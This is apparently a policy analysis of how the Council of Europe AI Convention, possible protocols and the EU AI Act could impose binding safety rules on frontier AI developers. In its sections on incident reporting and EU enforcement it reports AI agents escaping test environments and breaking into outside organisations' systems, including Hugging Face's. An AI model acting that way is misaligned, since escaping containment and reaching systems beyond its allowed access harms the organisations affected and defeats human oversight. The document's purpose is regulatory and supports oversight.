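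Finally, the monitor needs a legal right to work inside the company. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. METR took no payment for its assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. But METR still needed Anthropic's permission to enter. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord, but in it developers only pledged to work with outside evaluators. If a developer changes its mind, only a national law can keep the monitor inside, and the AI treaty does not clearly require such a law.

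### Can reporting and peer pressure work?

Ævarsdóttir's draft opinion for the Parliamentary Assembly argues that the follow-up system could become stronger over time. Each government has to explain what it does about private companies, first in its declaration and then in its reports. The draft opinion calls on the Conference to review properly how every Party carries out this duty, and to interpret the duty dynamically so that its demands can grow. Governments that lag behind, including non-members that choose the looser option for companies, would then face pressure from the others.

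The Budapest Convention on cybercrime provides good evidence for this. On monitoring, its text requires little more than that the Parties consult from time to time. Their committee has nevertheless assessed how countries apply particular articles, and since 2012 it has published guidance on how the treaty applies to new technology. In its first guidance note, the committee explained that "computer system" covers smartphones and tablets, which hardly existed when governments drafted the treaty. The AI treaty's Conference could similarly say that a model becomes "available for use" when a developer gives it to its own staff. This interpretation would not be binding, but a government that disagreed would have to defend its position to the others.

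The Conference could also borrow much of GRECO's method without amending the treaty. Its rules could provide for a detailed questionnaire, published answers, comments from independent experts and visits to countries that agree to them. It could then make specific recommendations and ask each government what it had done about them. Since the Conference must adopt its rules by consensus, the best time to agree on them may be early on, when there are few Parties.

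The cybercrime treaty is a less encouraging comparison on incentives, because police forces directly need other countries to carry it out. Other countries also benefit if Norway makes a developer test its models properly, but if it doesn't, they may not notice until something goes wrong. The developer's host country has jobs and investment to protect, and its neighbours may prefer not to criticise it, especially if they hope to buy its models or expect questions about their own record next.

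Peer pressure also takes time. Switzerland took about ten years to pass the law on party funding that GRECO wanted, and Denmark took three years to change its definition of rape. Both were responding to specific criticism from experts who had visited the country. A recommendation on frontier AI could be out of date before a government acted on it, unless it concerned something lasting, such as a duty to report incidents or a right of access for evaluators.

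Review by the other Parties is most likely to work on governments that have already made a clear promise. Once Norway is a Party, for example, the others can ask which law applies its declaration to companies that train frontier models, and whether anyone enforces that law. Ukraine's declaration gives them much less to check. The Conference of the Parties can invite the United States and China to share information but cannot review them unless they join.

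## How binding rules for frontier models could be added

The Conference of the Parties can interpret the Convention's duties but cannot create new ones, so states would have to agree on another instrument to make rules for frontier models binding. The drafters recognised in the preamble that the Convention "may be supplemented by further instruments". Article 23 also lets the Conference consider additions to the treaty, but neither passage obliges any government to propose an addition.

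A stricter treaty on frontier models would be compatible with the Convention. Article 22 allows Parties to go further than the Convention requires, and the explanatory report extends this to future international instruments as well as national laws.

Governments have not opened such a treaty for signature yet. The Convention is no. 225 in the Council of Europe's treaty series. According to the Council of Europe's monthly treaty lists, the next seven treaties, up to October 2026, deal with lawyers, mutual assistance in criminal cases, environmental crime, compensation for Ukraine, television series, terrorism and the proceeds of crime. One committee is working on large language models, but only on privacy. The Council of Europe's *Work Programme for the Period 2026-2029* (2025) commits its data protection committee to writing non-binding guidelines on systems built on these models.

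### Changing the treaty itself

Article 28 allows amendments to the Convention once it is in force. The procedure has four steps:

1. A Party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference of the Parties proposes an amendment, and the Secretary General sends it to all Parties.
2. If the proposal did not come from the Conference, the Conference gives the Committee of Ministers its opinion.
3. The Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve the text.
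4. Every Party has to accept it. The amendment takes effect on the thirtieth day after the last acceptance.

An amendment to the Convention under Article 28 binds no Party until every Party has accepted it. A single government could therefore block a duty to test frontier models by never responding to the proposal. The Council of Europe's explanatory report defends this rule as a way to keep the treaty the same for everyone. But the drafters intended Article 28 mainly for minor procedural and technical changes, and expected governments to make major changes through amending protocols.

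An amending protocol is a separate treaty that changes an existing one, and it can set its own conditions for taking effect. The best recent example is the Council of Europe's *Automatic Processing of Personal Data (Amending Protocol)* (2018), which updates its 1981 data protection convention. Lawyers call the new version Convention 108+. The protocol opened for signature on 10 October 2018 and enters into force when every Party to the old convention has ratified it or, since October 2023, when 38 of them have. In the second case, the new text would apply only among the states that have ratified it, so both versions of the convention would be in force at the same time.

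In the Council of Europe's *Decision of the Committee*, ministers urged governments to bring the protocol into force within three years. The protocol had 15 ratifications at the end of 2021. Eleven more states ratified it in 2023, none in 2024 and only two in 2025. The Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026) records the latest ratification, on 15 May 2026. That left the protocol four ratifications short of entering into force, more than seven and a half years after it opened for signature. The Council of Europe's treaty lists for June and for September to November 2026 show no further ratifications.

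Provisional application, a feature of Convention 108+, would be useful in a treaty on frontier AI. It lets a government start applying the amending protocol before it is in force. Norway did so from 1 February 2019, less than four months after signing, and Lithuania made a similar declaration, according to the Dutch government's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*. The arrangement works only between states that have both chosen it.

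Under Convention 108+, an amendment can take effect even if some governments never reply. The Committee of Ministers can decide unanimously that it will enter into force after three years unless a Party objects. The AI treaty has no such rule, although it is newer. The rule could not overcome opposition, because one objection delays the amendment for every Party until the objecting state accepts it. Three years is also a long time to wait for a change to rules on frontier models.

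### A protocol for the willing

The most natural route for frontier models is an additional protocol, which leaves the original treaty as it is and adds duties for the states that ratify the protocol. Countries that want only the Convention's general principles could keep them, and a reluctant Party could not stop the others from going further.

The cybercrime convention, for example, has a first additional protocol, opened in January 2003, that requires states to criminalise racist and xenophobic acts committed through computers. The United States is a Party to the convention but has never joined the protocol, because it conflicts with American free speech protections. By June 2026 the protocol had 38 Parties and the convention had 82, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

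The second protocol is a less encouraging precedent. It helps police obtain electronic evidence from abroad, partly by letting them directly ask service providers in other countries for customer details. Governments negotiated it from September 2017 to May 2021, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it that November. Twenty-two states signed it on 12 May 2022, the day it opened for signature, and the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists 52 signatories. But the protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. By autumn 2026, nine years after the talks began, it had four (Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica) and did not yet bind anyone.

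Police forces want this protocol, but many countries have to change their laws on evidence and data protection before they can ratify it, which helps explain the delay. A frontier protocol would probably face the same problem, because most countries have no law that lets an authority test a model or stop its release.

The stages before ratification can be fairly quick. *Council of Europe Adopts Additional Protocol to the Criminal Asset Recovery Convention* (Plachta, 2026) reports that the Committee of Ministers adopted a protocol on criminal assets on 15 May 2026. Eight states and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature, 14 October. An amending protocol on terrorism took longer. *Council of Europe Adopts Protocol Amending the Convention* (Plachta, 2025) dates its adoption to 9 July 2025, and it opened for signature on 26 May 2026.

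If the Committee of Ministers ordered a frontier protocol in early 2027, and drafting took about two years, as it did for the Convention, the text would be ready in 2029. If the protocol needed five ratifications and they came at the same pace as those for the cybercrime protocol, it would take effect in the mid-2030s. Governments could move much faster after a serious accident, but they would then write the rules in a hurry.

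All 46 member states, including those that cannot become Parties, can vote on adoption in the Committee of Ministers. If they all took part, adoption would need 31 votes. The 27 EU member states would need four others to adopt the text, and any 16 states could block it. The EU's position would therefore matter greatly even before ratification began.

The EU's exclusive competence would also affect how many ratifications a frontier protocol receives. The EU authorised its member states to ratify both Convention 108+ and the second cybercrime protocol on its behalf, so each state's ratification counts separately. If the EU joined a frontier protocol itself, as it joined the AI Convention, that would count as only one ratification.

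### Recommendations and a shared body

Recommendations are quicker because states don't have to ratify them. Both the Conference of the Parties and the Committee of Ministers can make them, and the Committee addresses its recommendations to all 46 member states, whether or not they have ratified the Convention. In April 2020 the Committee issued one on algorithmic systems and human rights. Formally, a single vote against can block a Committee recommendation, but since 1994 governments have informally agreed not to insist on unanimity.

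A recommendation from the Committee of Ministers could cover France and Germany, which cannot join the Convention, while one from the Conference could cover Japan or Canada if they ratified it. Neither recommendation would bind developers. They would be most useful for agreeing on definitions and test methods that governments could later make binding.

States can also set up a joint institution without a new treaty. In a partial agreement, some member states carry out and pay for an activity that the others do not want to join. An enlarged partial agreement is also open to non-member states. The Committee of Ministers authorises the activity by a two-thirds majority, and the interested states then adopt a resolution that sets out the body's tasks, membership and budget.

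GRECO, the anti-corruption group, is an enlarged partial agreement. So is the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which records claims for losses caused by Russia's invasion. The UN General Assembly recommended a register in November 2022, and the Committee of Ministers established it in May 2023. Canada, Japan and the EU take part in the register.

A frontier AI testing body could start in the same way. The United Kingdom could contribute the AI Security Institute's experience, and France and Germany could probably join because they would not be concluding a treaty on AI regulation. Smaller states could share the cost of experts they could not hire alone. But the body could test only the models that developers or national authorities gave it, because a resolution between governments imposes no duty on private companies. Members can also leave. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United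 States to withdraw from the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law and admits states outside the Council.

| Route | Whose agreement it needs | Whom it would bind | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment under Article 28 | The Committee of Ministers and every Party | Every Party | As slow as the slowest Party |
| Amending protocol | The Committee of Ministers, then as many states as the protocol requires | States that ratify | Convention 108+ still lacked four ratifications after seven and a half years |
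| Additional protocol | The Committee of Ministers, then a few willing states | States that ratify | Two to four years to draft, then often several more |
| Recommendation | The Conference or the Committee of Ministers | Nobody | Months to about two years |
| Enlarged partial agreement | Two thirds of the Committee of Ministers, then the states that join | Its members, but not developers | Six months to a year or so |

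The last two routes would combine well with an additional protocol. Governments could set up a testing body first, let it develop methods, and then negotiate a treaty that required developers to submit to its tests.

### How the European Pharmacopoeia stays up to date

A treaty with test methods in its main text would be out of date before it took effect. The Council of Europe has solved this problem for medicines with the European Pharmacopoeia. Eight states concluded a treaty on the pharmacopoeia in 1964. The treaty entered into force in 1974 and now has about 40 Parties, including the EU.

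The European Pharmacopoeia treaty obliges its Parties to develop common standards for medicines and make them official in their own territory. A commission of national experts writes the standards outside the treaty, in texts called monographs. Each monograph sets the tests that a substance must pass, for instance for identity and purity. The commission meets three times a year, and a new text usually applies about a year after adoption. National parliaments do not have to ratify each one.

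The procedure can also be much quicker. In early 2008 contaminated batches of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, caused severe reactions and deaths. The existing tests could not detect the contaminant, so the commission tightened them, and the revised monographs applied from 1 August that year.

This is the best precedent for a frontier standard because the basic duty is stable and binding, while experts can change the details. It also shows that the Council of Europe, though known as a human rights organisation, can run a technical body with real influence over companies.

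The comparison has limits. Chemists can agree on how to measure an impurity, but evaluators still disagree on how to tell whether a model might resist human control. The pharmacopoeia commission's technical decisions also need the support of every delegation that votes. That works for heparin because nobody benefits from a weak test, but it would work less well if a country feared that a new threshold would hurt its only frontier developer.

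### A frontier protocol, clause by clause

A workable protocol could be short. It would put the lasting duties in its articles and the numbers in annexes, roughly as follows.

**Article 1** would apply the protocol to any general-purpose model above a threshold in Annex A, and to any other model that the testing body designated because of its measured capabilities. It would cover models from the start of training, including those a company uses only internally. The article would have to say so explicitly, because the Convention exempts most research on unreleased systems.

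**Article 2** would require each Party to pass a law setting duties for developers on its territory. A declaration that it was taking "other appropriate measures" would not be enough. The law would require developers to assess the risks of loss of control, mass-casualty weapons and large-scale hacking, and to test a model before giving it to their own staff and again before release. If the results crossed a limit in Annex B, the developer could not proceed until the national authority had accepted its safeguards.

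The authority would therefore need more power than the Convention clearly gives it. The Council of Europe's Convention 108+ has suitable wording. It requires data protection authorities that can investigate, intervene, issue decisions and impose sanctions, and it forbids them to take instructions from anyone. Companies can appeal the authorities' decisions in court.

**Article 3 (testing body).** A joint institution, perhaps one already set up as an enlarged partial agreement, would run tests for Parties that lacked the staff. Developers would have to give it access to the model, including versions without the usual safeguards, and to internal records. Its staff would have a duty of secrecy, as data protection officials do under Convention 108+.

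**Article 4 (incident notice)** would require a developer to send the authority a first notice within, say, 72 hours of learning that a covered model had caused serious harm, escaped its test environment or come close to doing either. A full report would follow within a month. The authority would pass the notice to the testing body and to any Party whose people or computers might be affected.

The duty to report near misses could matter most. OpenAI saw its agents reach the internet in late May 2026, weeks before they entered Hugging Face's systems. If this article had applied, an authority would have learned of the first event in time to ask whether the company had fixed the weakness that allowed it.

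Under Article 5, a committee of the Parties would update the thresholds, test methods and reporting forms in the annexes on the testing body's advice. A change would apply after six months, except to a Party that had objected. In an emergency, the committee could put a change into force within weeks, but the change would lapse after a year unless the Parties confirmed it.

Letting a government opt out would weaken the common standard, but if every government had a veto instead, one developer's home state could block changes to the annexes. Some parliaments would also dislike giving a committee power to change binding rules, which is a good reason to keep the main duties and the power to stop a release in the articles.

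The committee's voting rule needs care because the EU could hold most of the votes. Suppose the EU had 27 votes, as it wants in the Conference of the Parties, and eight other Parties had one each. A four-fifths majority would be 28 of the 35 votes, so the EU could pass any change with the support of one other Party. Convention 108+ has a better rule for decisions on whether a Party complies. Those decisions need four fifths of the votes and also a majority of the Parties outside the EU, which in this example means five of the eight.

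Under Article 6, the protocol would enter into force after five ratifications, and states could apply it provisionally from the day they signed. A Party would have to give a year's notice to leave, because the Convention's notice period of three to four months is too short.

Five ratifications from countries without a frontier developer would achieve little at first, but such a low threshold would at least let the Parties build the testing body and gain experience. Negotiators might want to require ratification by particular states, such as the United States, but this could delay the rules indefinitely. The treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

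### Which models should it cover?

The threshold in Annex A determines which companies have duties. The EU and California both base their thresholds on training compute. For a typical language model, a developer can estimate this roughly as 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) × the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

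A threshold based on training compute suits a treaty because a company knows before training whether its model will exceed it, and an authority can check the company's reported figure against records of chips and electricity. But compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers need less of it to reach the same ability. They can also get by with less training compute if they train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or let a model reason for longer when it answers. A fixed threshold will therefore gradually miss dangerous models unless somebody keeps revising it.

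An alternative is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>), where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Because perplexity is measured on the finished model, it would reflect improvements in training methods that compute misses.

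But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text.

Perplexity would also be easy to game as a legal trigger, because a company could avoid regulation by making its model predict the test text badly. The result depends on the text chosen and on how the model divides words into tokens, so the testing body would need a secret collection of texts and a common unit. Some of the protocol's duties would also have to begin before training, when there is no model whose perplexity could be measured.

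Compute is therefore the better first test for a treaty, despite its faults. A company whose model crossed the compute threshold would have to notify the authority and let it test the model. The results, in biology or hacking for example, would determine whether the strictest duties applied. The authority could also extend the rules to models below the threshold that turned out to be dangerous. Developers could report perplexity as well, since a sudden improvement might be a useful warning, but no duty should depend on it alone.

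### What a human rights organisation cannot regulate

A protocol to the Convention would have to fit the Convention's purpose of protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. Testing whether models can help people make biological weapons would fit easily, because it protects the right to life. A rule against letting AI speed up a company's own research would be harder to justify, because its supporters would have to show how faster research could lead to a loss of control over AI, and then to deaths or the end of democratic government.

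Governments could avoid this problem by writing a separate treaty instead of a protocol. The Council of Europe's Statute allows common action in economic, social and scientific matters, which is how the organisation came to set standards for medicines. A separate treaty also would not inherit the Convention's exemptions for research and national security. But drafters would lose the Convention's definitions and Conference of the Parties, and would have to negotiate much more from the beginning.

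Neither kind of treaty could regulate national defence, because the Council of Europe's Statute excludes it. The text should state that a commercial model remains covered when armed forces buy it.

The national security exemption is more negotiable because the Convention makes it optional. The Parties to a protocol could agree not to use it for models that companies develop for general sale. They would find it harder to agree to share the tests. An evaluator may need to compare a model's answers with classified information to find out whether the model gives useful help with a nuclear or biological weapon. Governments are unlikely to give such information to an international testing body in Strasbourg, so for these risks that body might learn only whether a model passed or failed a national laboratory's tests.

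## The EU's AI Act as a regional law on frontier models

The European Union's AI Act already places binding duties directly on the companies that develop frontier models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties across all 27 member states.

The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies to companies without each member country having to pass its own version. Under Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A provider is normally the company that develops a model and releases it under its own name.

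### Which models face the strictest duties

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model sets no numerical threshold, but Commission guidelines from July 2025 add a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

A stricter tier covers models with systemic risk. These have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model can enter this tier in two ways:

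1. **Compute.** The Act presumes that a model belongs in the tier if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that the model lacks the capabilities in question, but the Commission decides.
2. **Designation.** The Commission can add a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other things.

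The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the EU's governments object. Much like the annexes in a frontier protocol, this allows the threshold to be kept current without renegotiating the law.

### What developers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

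- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- **Risk mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development.
- **Incident reporting.** It must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a reporting template and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.
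- **Security.** It must protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

These duties are quite general. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

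A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework stating how much risk it would accept. For each model, it then examines at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. If the risks are unacceptable under its own framework, it must not release the model until it has reduced them. It sends the AI Office a report by the time of release and normally has to bring in independent evaluators. The Code also sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

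The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign because it said the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with Article 55 but can show their compliance in other ways.

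Schwab and colleagues point out that the Code is legally weaker than it looks. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but only an official harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. The most detailed safety rules in the EU system therefore bind only the companies that have accepted them.

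### Powers, fines and delays

The duties on models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce risks. The Act also lets the Commission restrict a model's availability or require the provider to withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The €15 million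 maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The procedure gives the Commission much deeper access than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every kind of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. It may appoint outside experts after checking whether they have recent contracts with the provider or share owners or staff with it. Before the Commission can impose a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. These rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

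The Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if a provider appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Convention gives nobody a comparable power.

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament voted for them on 16 June 2026 (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and they took effect on 27 July. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, they postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI in products with their own safety laws now start in August 2028 instead of August 2027.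 The amendments don't change the duties on general-purpose models. They add bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images and on those that produce child sexual abuse material, and they let the AI Office impose daily penalties while a breach continues.

Schwab and colleagues report that Anton Leicht sees the repeated delays as a sign that the Act has faltered. This criticism is fair for the high-risk rules, but the model rules took effect on schedule. Leicht also worries that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, which is harder to answer because the Commission has not yet fined one.

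### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Huxiu's Chinese-language legal analysis, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reports that the office contacted more than 30 companies.

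The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents entered outside organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies test models in environments the models cannot escape. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control.

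Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that month, although the decision could slip to January. The Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

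### Does the research exemption cover the tests?

The companies' best defence is that the Act did not apply. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Huxiu reads this alongside the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" and concludes that the duties start only when a company releases a model in the EU. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so on this reading the Act would never have covered it.

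The Commission has three possible answers. The first is that the exception protects only unreleased models. One of the three Anthropic models involved in the company's incidents was a research prototype that it did not plan to release. If either of the others was already on sale in the EU at the time, Anthropic could not rely on the exception for it. The Commission's guidelines also treat later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle, so a research version of a released model may not count as a separate model.

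It could also rely on Article 55, which covers risks from a model's "development". Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument would work well against a company that had tested a released model carelessly. It is less convincing for an entirely separate research model, because Article 55 would have to apply to a model that the definition excludes.

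Finally, Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before release but keeps tests "in real world conditions" within the Act. The Act defines these as trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Although the agents reached the real world, both companies had meant their tests to stay closed, so the tests may not meet this definition. The Convention's wording would be more useful here, because its research exemption in Article 3(3) ends if a test could interfere with human rights, whatever the test's purpose.

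The Commission therefore has a reasonable case over released models and a weak one over the OpenAI research model. Incident reporting raises a similar problem. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report its incident under the Act, but that developers may not have to report future ones. OpenAI informed the AI Office, but a developer that disputed the duty to report might not.

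The outcome will also affect the Commission's power to stop a release, because the Commission can order interim measures only if a provider appears to have broken the Act. If the duties begin at release, a developer testing a dangerous new model in private may not have broken the Act yet, and the Commission might have to wait for the release before acting.

### How the Convention fits with the Act

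The EU does not plan a separate law to carry out the Convention, because the European Commission considers that the AI Act already covers most of the treaty's principles in more detail. A frontier developer that complies with the Act should therefore notice little difference when the Convention enters into force.

Article 27(2) of the Convention makes EU member states apply EU law among themselves, but not in a way that undermines the treaty's purpose or its full application to other Parties. If France and Germany were both Parties, for example, they would use the AI Act to settle a question between them about a frontier model. But France could not use the Act as a reason to ignore the Convention in its dealings with Switzerland.

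The clause has almost no effect for now, because the EU has joined alone. It could matter more for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, since it also covers other Parties to the extent that EU rules bind them.

The Convention still changes a few things inside the EU. International agreements that the EU concludes rank above its ordinary legislation, so EU courts would try to interpret the AI Act consistently with the Convention. If the EU later repealed the Act's duties on risk without replacing them, it could breach the Convention. It would have much more freedom to postpone or simplify those duties, because the Convention sets no deadlines. The EU will also have to report to the other Parties on what it does about private companies.

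The largest legal gap may be in research. The Commission's proposal treats the Act's scope as covering the Convention's, including the exemption for research, but the two exemptions end under different conditions. Suppose a developer in the EU runs a test that it believes is closed, and the model breaks into a hospital's computers in Switzerland. The Convention would probably apply, because the test could interfere with patients' privacy, but the AI Act might not apply. If it did not, the EU would have to rely on other laws to meet its treaty duties. Its data protection law would cover stolen patient records. Its law on hacking fits less well because it requires countries to punish intentional break-ins, and nobody at the company would have intended this one.

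### What the Convention could add outside the EU

The Commission's proposal presents the Convention's wider reach as an opportunity to promote trustworthy AI beyond the EU. How much the Convention would add in the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU depends partly on their relationship with the EU. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are due to adopt the AI Act through the European Economic Area. Another nine are EU candidates and would have to adopt the Act before joining: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Serbia, Türkiye and Ukraine. In these countries the Convention could introduce general duties earlier, but the stricter rules for frontier models would eventually come from the Act.

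The remaining seven Council of Europe members are Andorra, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Monaco, San Marino, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A company that released a new model in London and Zurich but kept it out of the EU would have no duties under the AI Act for that model. If the United Kingdom and Switzerland were Parties to the Convention, they would at least have to address the risks.

Switzerland and the United Kingdom would both benefit from this pressure. Schwab and colleagues found no Swiss provisions on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation or incident reporting that met their test. The United Kingdom had many more provisions, but ten of those on risk assessment place the duty on a public authority. British officials monitor the risks themselves and mostly do not require developers to assess them. The Convention might not change this, because both governments could choose "other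 appropriate measures" for companies.

### How unusual the Act is

Schwab and colleagues' study is the best available evidence on how far other countries have followed the EU. In June and July 2026 they searched the official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites of 19 countries and territories, and added the EU's rules as a twentieth jurisdiction. They accepted only primary texts and coded each provision separately, recording who had a duty, when it applied and whether it was binding. If a complete search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

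The final set contains 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and even these are often imprecise, since 15 of the 20 binding instruments impose duties without defining general-purpose AI. Most of the definitions are in guidance and strategies, where developers can ignore them without legal consequences. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on systemic risk assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority.

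South Korea comes closest to the EU. Its AI law requires providers across the whole economy to assess and manage risks, and the country is the only other jurisdiction in the sample that both uses a capability threshold and lets an authority designate models. But only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

According to Schwab and colleagues, the eight jurisdictions in the sample that negotiated or signed the Convention took on no duties specific to general-purpose models by doing so. A government looking for a ready-made frontier rule would therefore have to take it from the EU rather than the Council of Europe.

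The method favours the EU somewhat. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act, and they acknowledge that this partly explains why the Act covers all of them. They chose the sample for regional spread and influence, and studied what the rules require, not whether anyone follows them. None of this undermines the finding on evaluation, which depends on whether a binding duty exists.

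### A law or a treaty as the template

Measured against the six elements of a frontier safety standard, the AI Act does much better than the Convention.

| Element | Convention | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the models covered | Absent | Present: a compute threshold and a power to designate |
| Risk assessment by the developer | Partial | Present: Article 55 |
| Testing before release and internal use | Partial | Partial: evaluation is compulsory, but lawyers dispute whether the duty covers unreleased models |
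| Incident reporting to an authority | Absent | Present, but without near misses |
| Independent checking | Partial | Partial: the Commission may test a model but does not have to, and regular outside evaluation depends on the Code |
| Power to stop a release | Absent | Present for breaches of the Act, with the same doubt about unreleased models |

These differences come largely from institutions that the EU has and the Council of Europe lacks. The first is a legislature. The European Parliament and the EU's governments can impose duties on companies throughout the EU by majority vote, even if some member states disagree.

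The EU also has a regulator, the AI Office. It has 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. This may not be enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. But even 40 people with a legal right to enter a developer's systems can do more than a Conference of the Parties that has to rely on governments' reports.

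The third institution is a court with power over companies. A developer can appeal a Commission fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The European Court of Human Rights rules only against states, so it could not order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model.

The EU's model requires governments to give up control over the rules. The same majority that passes a strict law can also loosen it quickly. The EU took only about eight months to propose and adopt the amendments that delayed the high-risk rules, whereas a single Party to the Convention could block an amendment that weakened it. A treaty is therefore more stable, which would help protect rules on frontier models from being weakened but would also hinder the frequent updates they need.

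A protocol on frontier AI could narrow the gap by requiring each Party to pass a law like the AI Act's rules on AI models and to give a regulator and the courts the power to enforce it. The United Kingdom could do this with the staff it already has at the AI Security Institute.

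## What other regional organisations could copy

The African Union (AU), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Organization of American States (OAS) cannot pass laws that bind companies directly, as the EU can. A treaty is therefore the more realistic model for them. None of them has written an AI treaty, and each lacks something that helped the Council of Europe write the Convention.

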